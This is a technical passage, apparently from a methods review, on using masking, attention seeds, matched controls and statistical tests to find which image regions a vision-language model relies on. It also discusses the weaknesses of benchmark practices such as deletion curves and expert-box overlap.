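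The next choice is how much of the map to keep. Wen and colleagues keep the top 30%, cover it all with grey at once and measure the fall in the probability of the same word. They use this fall, together with the changes between layers, to detect objects the model has invented. The fall doesn't locate the evidence, because 30% of a 16 × 16 grid is about 77 patches and one measurement for all of them can't show which mattered. To find those patches, an experimenter could keep the top 10%, join patches that touch and hide each group separately.

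A threshold can also cut an object in half. Kang and colleagues avoid this by first grouping patches that have similar features in a separate vision model, DINOv3, which usually gives 16 to 128 regions. They predicted the effect of hiding a region more accurately with these groups than with random rectangles or a regular division of the image. The seeds can then be the groups with the highest average attention, since total attention would favour large groups.

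Finding candidate regions that attention did not pick requires another selection method. When the model is unsure of a claim, *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) returns to regions with less than a fifth of the map's maximum attention. It enlarges these regions and asks the model about them, but an experimenter could mask them instead. The experimenter would need to remove the sinks first, because one patch with very high attention can put almost the whole image below that threshold.

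A segmentation model, which divides an image into objects and surfaces, can supply other candidate regions to mask. The horizontal and vertical strips from *AnswerMap* are another option, and they take 16 passes and don't use attention. Masking the remaining area with a few large squares helps catch evidence that none of these methods identifies as an object.

### Hiding, growing and combining regions

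Hiding all the candidates together is a useful check before testing them separately. If the score barely changes, either the model isn't using the image much or there is enough evidence elsewhere in the image, in which case the list needs new candidates. If the score falls a lot, but hiding each candidate alone doesn't lower it, the evidence is probably repeated across candidates, and they should be tested in groups.

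The controls should come from outside the candidate list. In *AnswerMap*'s TextVQA test, deleting random cells changed 8.2% of answers, but only 3.3% when the cells were outside the regions marked by the maps. Some of the unrestricted random cells evidently covered useful evidence, which makes a good candidate look weaker than it is. However, almost any candidate would beat a control made only of blank wall, so the control should also resemble the candidate in size and position.

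Candidates with clearly larger drops than their controls go on to the next stage. To grow a region, the experimenter also hides the patches around it and keeps the larger region if the drop increases by more than it would from hiding random patches. To shrink a region, the experimenter restores one part at a time and removes from the region any part whose restoration makes no difference to the drop.

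The experimenter can combine regions using the search from *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, which keeps each selected region hidden while testing the rest. The search stops when hiding any remaining region would add a drop smaller than a threshold. A reasonable threshold is the largest drop among the controls, and the experimenter can also limit the number of passes. Setting both limits in advance keeps the experimenter from searching until an expected region turns up.

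### An invented example

Suppose a VLM is given an image of a kitchen, divided into 256 patches, and asked "Is the kettle plugged in?" The score is the margin of "yes" over "no", which is 4.0 on the full image. The candidates for masking are eight seeds from attention and four regions from a segmentation model. Masking each of these 12 candidates and 12 matched controls with two different fills takes 49 passes, including one for the full image. Masking every patch separately would take 257 passes with one fill and 513 with two.

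The drops in this table are averages over the two fills:

| Region hidden | Why it was tested | Score left | Score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of bare wall | Most attended | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Kettle and the start of its cord | Second most attended | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Wall socket | Not picked by attention | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Kettle and socket together | Both had large drops | −0.6 | 4.6 |
| Matched controls | Comparison | About 3.8 | About 0.2 |

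The wall is the brightest region in the attention map, but hiding it has no more effect than hiding a control, so it is probably an attention sink. Testing it took only two passes, plus two more for the control. Hiding the kettle causes a drop more than ten times as large as hiding its controls does, which is good evidence that the model relies on the kettle.

The list needs candidates from sources other than attention, as the socket shows. A search guided by attention alone would have stopped at the kettle, even though the model still preferred "yes" by 1.5 with the kettle hidden. The socket may have received little attention because the question doesn't mention it.

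Hiding the kettle and socket together changes the answer to "no" by a small margin. The joint drop is 4.6, and the separate drops add up to 4.3. The difference of 0.3 is too close to the effect of an ordinary control to show that either region was compensating for the other. The pair covers more of the image than either region alone, so it needs its own control of the same total size. Testing the pair and that control with both fills brings the total to 53 passes.

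### Regions that never reach the list

The main risk is that the list leaves out an important region. Masking can rule out a bad seed, as it did with the wall, but it can't recover a region that isn't on the list. If the segmentation model had merged the socket with the wall and the socket had received little attention, the experimenter would have missed it even if every result in the table was correct.

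Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correlation*, measured how often attention misses important tokens. Their aim was to speed up VLMs by discarding image tokens that hardly affect the answer. They took 200 questions, sampled 32 image tokens for each, and set one token at a time to zero in LLaVA-1.5. The effect of a token was the size of the change in the log-probability of a fixed answer word. They then compared these effects with scores that need no masking:

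| Score | Rank correlation with measured effect | Share of the 8 most influential tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.25 | 40.4% |
| Gradient, from an early layer | 0.59 | 67.5% |
| The same gradient, corrected for the text | 0.67 | 73.9% |
| Gradient, from the model's final output | 0.76 | 81.8% |

Choosing 8 of the 32 tokens at random would find 25% of the most influential ones on average. Choosing them by attention finds about 40%. Choosing them by gradients finds many more, so the measured effects aren't simply too noisy to predict.

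One weakness is that the fixed answer word came from a prediction at layer 9, which matched the model's final prediction in only 64% of cases. When Zheng and colleagues used the final prediction instead, the correlation for the corrected gradient was 0.63, so the choice of word doesn't explain its advantage over the uncorrected version, which scored 0.55. The rankings they got by setting tokens to zero and by deleting them had a correlation of 0.82, which suggests that the results don't depend much on the removal method.

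A masking experiment can use the model's final output to decide where to mask, whereas a method that speeds up the model has to act before that output is available. If gradients are available, one forward and one backward pass should therefore give better seeds than attention alone. Gradients can be close to zero when evidence is repeated, so it is safer to combine them with attention than to replace attention with them.

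A small fall in probability after masking may mean that the model relied on its language habits instead of the image, as Wen and colleagues interpret it, or that it relied on part of the image that the attention map missed. Their detector identifies invented objects in LLaVA's captions well, with an area under the curve of 87.4%, against 81.8% for the best competing method, but this result doesn't show which explanation is right for any single word.

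The best way to estimate how often a procedure misses something is to check a random sample of images in full. For a collection of 1,000 images like the kitchen, it could go as follows:

1. Run the seeded procedure on all 1,000 images, at 49 passes each.
2. Choose 40 images at random and hide each of their 256 patches in turn.
3. Find patches with drops larger than those of the controls, and repeat the test on them with a second fill. With 256 tests per image, some patches will pass a single test by chance.
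4. Count the images in which at least one of these patches lies outside every candidate region.

If this happens in 9 of the 40 images, the estimated share of images with a missed region is 22.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 38%. If it happens in none, the true share could still be as high as about 7%. Excluding the repeat tests, the seeded procedure and the sample sweeps together take just over 59,000 passes, compared with 257,000 for sweeping every image.

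This estimate is probably too low, because hiding single patches misses repeated and spread-out evidence. Sliding a 4 × 4 square across the sampled images would catch more of the spread-out evidence, but would require 169 extra passes per image. Detecting repeated evidence would require running one of the searches over sets of regions on the same images.

As a quick check for missed evidence in an image, the experimenter can hide all the regions the procedure found and compare the score with the score on a blank image. In the kitchen example, hiding the kettle and socket left a score of −0.6. A blank-image score of about −0.6 would give little sign of missed evidence. If the blank image scored −3, something still visible would be supporting "yes", and the search should continue. The comparison is only approximate because a blank image is an unusual input.

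### Predicting the effect of masking from attention

Experimenters can also use masking to learn how much weight to give each attention head. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) did this for text by hiding random sets of words, measuring how the model's output changed, and weighting the heads so that their attention best predicted those changes. The method worked even where a plain average over heads was inaccurate.

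Kang and colleagues apply this idea to images in a method called vStream. For each region k, they predict the score drop as

predicted drop = Σₕ wₕ aₕ(k)

where aₕ(k) is the average attention from the chosen words to region k in head h, and wₕ is that head's learned weight. Suppose one head gives 0.5 of its attention to a wall and 0.1 to a dog, while another gives 0.1 to the wall and 0.3 to the dog. A plain average ranks the wall first, by 0.30 to 0.20. If the first head's attention has little to do with the effects of masking, training might give the heads weights of 0.1 and 2. The wall then scores 0.25 and the dog 0.61.

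Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each and took about four and a half hours on one GPU. That is 64,000 masked runs, about as many as it takes to sweep 250 images with 256 patches. New images then need no masking at all. On Qwen3-VL, the method compared with others as follows:

| Method | Rank correlation with measured effects | Drop from hiding the top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
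|---|---|---|---|
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

Random scores would normally have a correlation of about zero. The 0.31 may arise because the test compares sets of regions of different sizes, and hiding more regions usually does more harm whatever their scores. Average attention is therefore only slightly better than random here, while the learned weights recover much more of the information.

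The weights learned for each head depend on the task. A version trained only on mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents. Training on a mixture of tasks removed this problem. Each head also has the same weight for every image, which is a limitation because an attention weight's effect depends on the value vector it multiplies.

Kang and colleagues measured a region's effect by blocking attention to its tokens, so their predictions don't include information that had already spread to other tokens. For an experiment on pixels, vStream is therefore best used to rank candidate regions before masking them as the final test.

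*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) also avoids repeated masking. It computes Shapley values from gradient-weighted attention instead of from the model's output on masked images. In the simplest of the method's three versions, the value of a set of patches is the sum of their individual weights. Each patch adds the same amount regardless of the order in which patches are added, so its Shapley value is just its weight. This version therefore can't detect that two stop signs contain the same evidence, though detecting such overlap was a main reason for using Shapley values. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the results are only as faithful to the model as the attention-based substitute is.

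### Candidates from patch embeddings and segmentation

Other methods choose where to mask without using attention weights. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the contents of the patch tokens. CAST, the method in *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs* (Lu, Dukre and colleagues, 2026), uses a segmentation model. CSGR, the search in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, also starts from segments.

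| Method | Source of candidates | Number per image | Fill | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | Patch tokens | 63 on average | Black with added noise | Map for an image classifier |
| CAST | Medical segmentation | Up to 16 | Blur and mean colour | One region to guide a medical VLM |
| CSGR | General segmentation | About 7 | Generated content | Labels for training VLMs |

In a base-size vision transformer, each patch token has 768 entries. ViT-CX takes the same entry from every token and arranges the values by patch position, which gives a rough map that can serve as a soft mask. Most of the 768 masks are very similar, so ViT-CX merges them into about 63. It then runs the classifier on the image under each mask and averages the results, much as RISE does with random masks.

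On DeiT-B, a similar vision transformer, 70 of these masks gave a deletion score of 0.211 and an insertion score of 0.802, compared with 0.323 and 0.734 for 5,000 random masks. Choosing the masks well therefore improved the map and greatly reduced the computation.

ViT-CX also beat the best attention-based map on the standard transformer, with a deletion score of 0.161 against 0.180 and an insertion score of 0.620 against 0.556. The attention-based methods did no masking, so this result doesn't show that patch tokens are a better source of candidate masks than attention. A fair comparison would use attention maps as the masks and leave the rest of ViT-CX unchanged.

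Xie and colleagues found two problems that can affect any list of masks. The first is that a mask can hide an object but leave its outline visible. When one mask covered a goldfish in black, the classifier still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973. Adding faint noise to the hidden area lowered this to 0.005. The second problem is that the masks may leave some pixels visible more often than others. On about 21% of test images, the average probability of the class under the masks was above 0.9, so almost any part of the image was enough for the classifier to recognize the class. Adding up the results then makes a pixel look important just because many masks leave it visible. ViT-CX corrects for this by dividing each pixel's total by the number of times it was visible.

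CAST hides up to 16 anatomical regions and measures how much less likely the model's draft answer becomes. It chooses the region m with the highest value of

S(m) = average drop − λ × area − μ × variance of the drops under the two fills

with λ and μ both set to 0.1. The last term lowers the score of regions whose effect depends on the fill, but only slightly. If a region has a drop of 3 with blur and 1 with the mean colour, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the region loses just 0.1. A region whose large drop comes mostly from one fill could still win.

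The chosen region then guides the model as it writes its final answer. On one medical VLM, choosing a region at random lowered overall accuracy by 4.4%, using only blur lowered it by 3.3%, and using only the mean colour lowered it by 4.0%. These results support testing the candidates and using two fills, but they measure whether the region improves the final answer, not whether the original answer relied on it. CAST also selects only one region, so it would have found the kettle or the socket but not both.

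CSGR fills each segment with generated content and runs the search separately on two judge models, Qwen3-VL 32B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B. It keeps only the area that both searches selected, then checks that changing this area still affects both models. This took an average of 47 model calls per image and produced labels for 2,019 of 5,000 questions. On a smaller set of 100, two judges agreed on a region in 45 cases. Accepting a majority vote among five judges raised this to 71.

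The agreement rule makes sense for training labels, because it removes regions that matter to only one model. It is less suitable for explaining a particular model, which may rely on a region that the other does not use. The labels seem useful for training. Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on the answers alone gave 82.3% accuracy on held-out questions, and also training it to attend to the labelled regions raised this to 85.8%.

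CSGR's fill is a greater concern for locating evidence because the test measures the effect of adding new content as well as removing the old. A judge model lists objects that would make the correct answer false if they appeared in the hidden area, and the image generator uses this list to fill it. In counting questions, the method sometimes marked the background as important because the generator could paint extra objects there. It also sometimes marked an object as the only important region when the question was about its shadow.

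Segmentation and attention are likely to miss different regions. A segmentation model may not propose a shadow, a reflection or part of a plain surface. Attention can mark any patch, but may miss an object that the question doesn't name. To compare them, an experimenter could take 12 candidate regions of similar size per image from each source, use the same fills and controls, and count how many of the important patches found by full sweeps fall within each set. If the two sources rarely miss the same patches, six regions from each could include more of the important patches than 12 from either one.

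## Checking that the located region is the right one

A search for the most important region always returns one, even if the model ignored the image, because some region has to have the largest score drop. The checks should therefore start by removing the whole image. If that barely changes the score, there is usually little to locate.

### Removing the whole image

The score without the image is what the model can reach from the text alone. *BTS* (2026) measures this in a VLM by deleting the image tokens and keeping the question and any earlier words of the answer. This takes one text-only pass and, unlike blurring or covering the picture, leaves no visual input. An image classifier has no text input, so the experimenter has to give it a blank picture, which may not be neutral. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier confidently predicted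 particular classes for most of the common fills, even when the fill covered the entire image.

How accurately a model can answer without the image depends on the questions. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave models 960 questions with answer options, and their accuracy was 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six models answered 40–69% of a set of basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that removing the images lowered accuracy by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On one multiple-choice task, Gemma 4 scored 100% without images, apparently because the task's layout was fixed.

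*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) ran five models on 4,751 questions without the images, and at least one model was right on 2,190 of them (46%). The 46% figure overstates how often any single model can guess correctly. For example, if two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right.

The run without the image should use exactly the same prompt as the run with it, because the wording can change how well a model does without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) describes a model that ranked first on a standard set of chest X-ray questions without receiving any images. Models did worse when the prompt told them to guess without an image than when it let them assume there was one.

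A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one, so the change in margin is more informative than whether the answer is correct. If the margin is 4.0 with the image and 3.8 without it, the image hardly affects the answer, unless it contains evidence for both answers that cancels out. If the margin without the image is instead −1.0, the image raises the margin by 5.0, and a region whose masking lowers it by 2.5 accounts for half of that. The regions' shares needn't add up to one, because their evidence may overlap.

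### When the image matters but the region doesn't

POPE is a widely used set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted image tokens at random before they reached the language model. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and two larger models showed no steady decline.

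The models still needed the image, as tests on the pixels showed. The table gives accuracy on POPE in percent.

| Model | Full image | 75% blacked out | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 77 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94 | 80 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 81 | 50 |

Without the image, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Blacking out 75% of the picture lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 18 percentage points, about six times as much as deleting 75% of its tokens. One likely reason, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the vision encoder had already mixed information between patches. Random deletion also leaves a few tokens from every large object. The small loss from deleting tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't need most of the picture.

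Lan and colleagues then used only pictures that contained the object in question. Seven models answered "yes" for 93–99% of these pictures, for 67–94% when a black mask covered exactly the object, and for 44–84% when a black box also covered its immediate surroundings. When an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, the six models tested still answered "yes" for 27–63%. All three edits reduced the margin of "yes" over "no", often without changing the answer, so accuracy alone would have missed much of the effect.

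Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured this effect for each question separately. A detector located the object named in the question, and Zhang blurred it heavily and computed a Visual Sensitivity Index:

VSI = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v) / p_blur(v))

Here p(v) is the probability of v as the next token on the full image, and p_blur(v) is its probability with the region blurred. The index is zero if blurring doesn't change the probabilities, and Zhang called a question insensitive if its index was below 0.05. Across six VLMs and three question sets, 40% to 97% of questions were insensitive, depending on the model and set. In a closer test of Qwen3-VL-8B, about 42% were insensitive to blurring or covering the region, but only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole image.

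The 97% can include answers that relied on the region, because the index uses probabilities and therefore saturates. When a margin falls from 6.9 to 3.9, as in the earlier example, the index is only 0.016, and the question counts as insensitive despite the large drop. The highest shares of insensitive questions also tended to come from a set with many charts and diagrams, where the detector has trouble isolating the relevant part.

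Zhang also trained probes on the models' vision encoders to distinguish blurred images from clean ones. On 83 insensitive questions, the probes were right 72–79% of the time, while the models' top answers changed in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder represents the change but the language model doesn't use it. However, the probes may detect only the blur, which they could do even if the blurred region contained nothing useful.

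The same questions tended to be insensitive in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, so the cause may often be the questions and pictures. For example, a scene may make an object easy to guess.

### Comparing the region with controls

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, November 2026) illustrates why tests that hide a region should also hide other regions as controls. Oh and Lee trained five VLMs on videos filmed from cars to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping the same speed. In frames from before a collision, they hid the object that caused the accident or, as a control, an irrelevant object or part of the background. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed.

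| Model | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 45.5 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4 | 39.6 | 41.4 |

The first column shows that hiding the cause of the accident changed over 40% of the models' decisions. The other two columns show that hiding almost anything had a similar effect, so the first column alone doesn't establish that those decisions depended on the cause. People, by contrast, changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. Oh and Lee tested 16 versions of the models, half of them trained to reason about how the accident could have been avoided. The effect of hiding the cause never exceeded both controls by more than 3.5 percentage points in any version.

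These small models were also poor at the task. Without the reasoning training, they chose "stop" in only 17–22% of the cases that called for it, so they may rarely have used the cause correctly, which would leave little to detect. Their decisions may have been unstable too. Running the unaltered videos twice would show how many decisions change by chance.

The fill needs a separate check, because a search tends to select regions where the fill itself lowers the score. Suppose losing the content of any of 12 regions would lower the score by 1, and a black fill lowers it by a further 0 to 2, depending on the region. The search will pick a region with a drop near 3, although its content matters no more than that of the others. With a generated background as the fill, that region's drop will probably be similar to the others'. It is therefore best to choose the region with one fill, then test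 it and its controls with another.

Hiding the region tests only whether the transformer needs it. To test whether the region is enough on its own, the experimenter should also show it alone and compare the score with those for a blank image and for control regions of the same size, also shown alone.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Many methods rank every patch instead of returning one region. Researchers usually test such a ranking with the deletion and insertion tests described earlier. For each test, they plot the class probability after every step and summarise the result as the area under the curve.

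Suppose the probability is 0.9 on the full image and 0.1 on a blank one, and the experimenter deletes a quarter of the image at a time. With a good ranking, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.275. With a poor ranking they might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.55.

The main weakness of these tests is that the choice of fill can determine which methods score best. Picard and colleagues prove this for a linear model, whose output is Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Setting input i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. Occlusion with a zero fill measures this change, so it gives the best possible deletion ranking, as do RISE and two gradient-based methods. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to an input, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average. The best ranking for the same model then depends only on the weights, and methods that use only the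 gradient score best.

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on a real image classifier and found that the ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the fill used to replace deleted pixels. The ranking by insertion score was more stable, but about 80% of that score came from images very unlike the training data.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found a similar problem with deletion in a vision transformer that classifies breast scans. Lower deletion scores are better.

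| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity in the scan | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Filling random patches with black, which was far darker than anything in the scans, hurt the classifier almost as much as filling the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The test could therefore barely distinguish a good ranking from a random one, whereas blocking attention separated them clearly. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the methods may rank differently in a stronger model.

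Part of the gradient methods' advantage came from using the class that the test scored. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its score with attention blocked worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Plain attention from the last layer, which doesn't depend on the class, scored 0.407.

A method can also have an advantage because it closely resembles the test. For text models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method that zeroes parts of the input should in theory get the best possible scores on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its image method directly on deletion and insertion scores. In both cases, as with EAGLE's search, a good score is only partial evidence that the method found what the model normally uses.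 A more independent test removes the region in a different way from the search, for example by blocking attention to a region that was found by painting over pixels.

### Random weights and retraining

An older check tests whether an importance map depends on the model's weights. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed its importance maps. Some maps hardly changed, which means they reflected the image, for example its edges, and couldn't explain what the model had learned. This check is useful for an attention map that will supply seeds, but a map can pass it and still mark the wrong region.

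Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, or "remove and retrain", to address the problem that masked images are unfamiliar to the model. The test removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new model on the altered images and measures the loss of accuracy. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several methods did little better than random rankings. ROAR detects whether the removed pixels contained information that the new model couldn't get elsewhere, but not whether the original model relied on them. If someone removed the source tags from the horse pictures and trained a new classifier, it could learn to recognise the horses, even though the original had relied on the tags. Its accuracy might be barely lower than the original's, and ROAR would wrongly rate the tags as unimportant.

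ROAD, or "remove and debias", works without retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the mask harder to detect. Comparing its results with a flat fill's can expose a ranking that scores well only because the shape of the mask reveals the class, as with the giraffe-shaped patch.

### How many controls a region needs

To test whether a region's drop is unusually large, the experimenter can hide R random controls in the same way and compute a rank p-value:

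p = (1 + number of controls with a drop at least as large) / (R + 1)

If the region were another random draw like the R controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the R + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(R + 1), which is the smallest possible p-value. With 19 controls this is 0.05, so the region's drop has to be larger than all of theirs to reach the usual threshold. With 9 controls the p-value can't go below 0.1, however large the region's drop is.

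Testing several regions requires more controls, because each test is another chance of a false positive. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. For 12 regions that is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The next p-value only has to pass 0.05/11, and so on, but the procedure stops at the first failure. The smallest p-value can therefore pass only if

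1 / (R + 1) ≤ 0.05 / 12

which requires at least 239 controls. Too few controls also limited most of the tests on attention heads described earlier.

Giving each of the 12 regions its own 239 controls would take 2,868 passes with one fill, about 11 times as many as masking the patches of a 256-patch image one at a time. Regions of the same size and similar position can share controls. A single image may not contain enough controls for a region. A 4 × 4 square has only 169 possible positions on a 16 × 16 grid, including its own, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/169, or 0.0059.

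Applying the same search to the controls takes less computation. The experimenter draws 19 sets of 12 controls, with one control matched to each candidate, and records the largest drop in each set. This takes 228 control passes. If the best candidate has a larger drop than all 19 recorded drops, its p-value is 0.05, which already accounts for picking the best of 12. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose one region using one fill and test only that region with a second fill, which needs just 19 controls.

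A report should give the size of the drop that masking causes along with the p-value, because a p-value doesn't measure how much the region matters. Zhang, for example, used 100,000 random shuffles to test whether different models were insensitive to the same questions. Three of the four comparisons reached p < 0.00001, the lowest value that number of shuffles allows, although the correlations ranged from only 0.20 to 0.55.

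For a claim about many images, each image counts as one observation. The experimenter subtracts the average control drop from the region's drop in each image, then resamples the images to get a confidence interval. Treating 256 patches from one photograph as 256 independent observations would make the interval far too narrow.

### Tests with known answers

A masking procedure can be tested on images where the experimenter already knows which region matters. For example, the experimenter can train a classifier on pictures in which a small symbol always accompanies one class, then check that moving the symbol to other pictures changes the predictions. A good masking procedure should locate the symbol.

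An experimenter can test an existing VLM without training it by pasting a random four-digit number somewhere in a photograph and asking the model to read it. A correct answer almost certainly depends on those pixels, because the rest of the scene gives no clue to the number. However, planted cues are usually small, sharp and in one place, so a procedure that finds them may still miss evidence that is repeated or spread out.

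Xiong and colleagues created a more realistic test in May 2026 from three collections of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around signs of disease. They asked six VLMs "Is there evidence of [the finding] in the image?" and kept a case only if it passed three steps:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image editor replaced the finding inside the expert's box with normal-looking tissue.
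3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor altered everything outside the box.

The second step tests necessity. The third is a mild test of sufficiency, because the edited surroundings still look like a chest.

The filter left 1,880 cases with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning. At most about a third of the correct answers passed for any model and collection. Gemma 3 4B answered 85% of the questions from one collection correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed. All the questions were about findings that were present, so a model that always answered "yes" would have answered them all correctly.

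Xiong and colleagues then compared 11 existing methods with their own, MedFocus. They turned each map into boxes and measured the overlap with the expert's box as the shared area divided by the combined area. The table gives some of the results for direct answers, in percent.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
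| Asking the model, then segmenting | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| One selected attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

The boxes from gradient-weighted attention contained virtually all of the expert's region and a lot outside it, so they probably covered almost the whole X-ray. If so, marking the entire image would score about as well as this method, which appears to be the best existing one on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR.

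The results also depended on how the maps were converted into boxes. At first, Xiong and colleagues kept only the top tenth of each map's values. When they tuned this threshold on separate questions, the average overlap rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the attention head and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. This almost eliminated the gap between the two methods. Both scored about the same as gradient-weighted attention, which averaged 26.3%, and below MedFocus, which averaged 37.9%.

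### How MedFocus works

MedFocus masks parts of the anatomy instead of squares:

1. It matches the X-ray to a normal one on which 11 regions, such as the left lung and the heart, are already outlined, and transfers the outlines. A segmentation model then refines them.
2. It blacks out the box around each region in turn, and around four left-and-right pairs such as both lungs.
3. For each mask, it feeds the original answer back to the model and adds up the falls in the log-probability of its tokens, ignoring any rises.
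4. It returns the region or pair with the largest total. If no total corresponds to a fall of more than a quarter in the answer's probability, it returns the whole image.

This takes 15 masked runs. Masking with black boxes worked better than masking with generated tissue, with an average overlap of 37.9% compared with 32.3%, even though Xiong and colleagues had used generated tissue to build the test. MedFocus's lead therefore doesn't come from searching with the same kind of edit that they used to build the test.

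Its candidate boxes probably give it an advantage. They follow the anatomy, and their list of regions comes from ImaGenome, one of the three collections in the test. The other methods had to produce their own boxes. A fairer comparison would let every method choose from the same 15 boxes, for example by taking the one with the highest average attention.

Ignoring rises in probability may also distort the results for long answers, because small random falls add up without any rises to cancel them. This could favour large regions. MedFocus selected the left lung, alone or as part of a pair, for 59–75% of direct answers and 80–87% of reasoned ones, depending on the collection. Xiong and colleagues suggest instead that models use broader areas when they reason.

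They also ran a matched control on some of the cases. When they hid the region MedFocus chose, the average probability of the original answer was 0.22, compared with 0.57 when they hid a box of the same size on the opposite side of the image. This is good evidence that the chosen regions matter, but part of the difference is due to selection, because MedFocus picked the strongest of 15 masks while the control was a single box. Comparing it with the strongest of 15 control boxes would remove this advantage.

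### Why agreement with experts is a different test

A test that compares a map with an object's bounding box penalises a faithful map if the classifier relies on the surroundings, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also points out. The test also rewards a map that marks the object, even if hiding the object doesn't change the classifier's output.

The boxes in Xiong and colleagues' test are a better standard because the edits showed that each one mattered to the particular model. But the model may also have used evidence outside the box, so a method that marks other areas isn't necessarily wrong. The test also covers only correct answers, and the filter removes cases where the evidence is repeated elsewhere in the image, because editing one copy wouldn't change the answer.

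### What to report

A report of a located region should state:

- the model, the exact prompt, the internal score and any answer kept fixed
- the score on the full image and with the image removed
- how the search chose the region, how many candidates it tried, and what share of the image the region covers
- the score drop under each fill, including at least one that the search didn't use
- the number of controls, how they match the region, and their score drops
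- the score with only the region visible, compared with controls shown in the same way
- the p-value and any correction for multiple tests or, for a claim about many images, the number of images and a confidence interval
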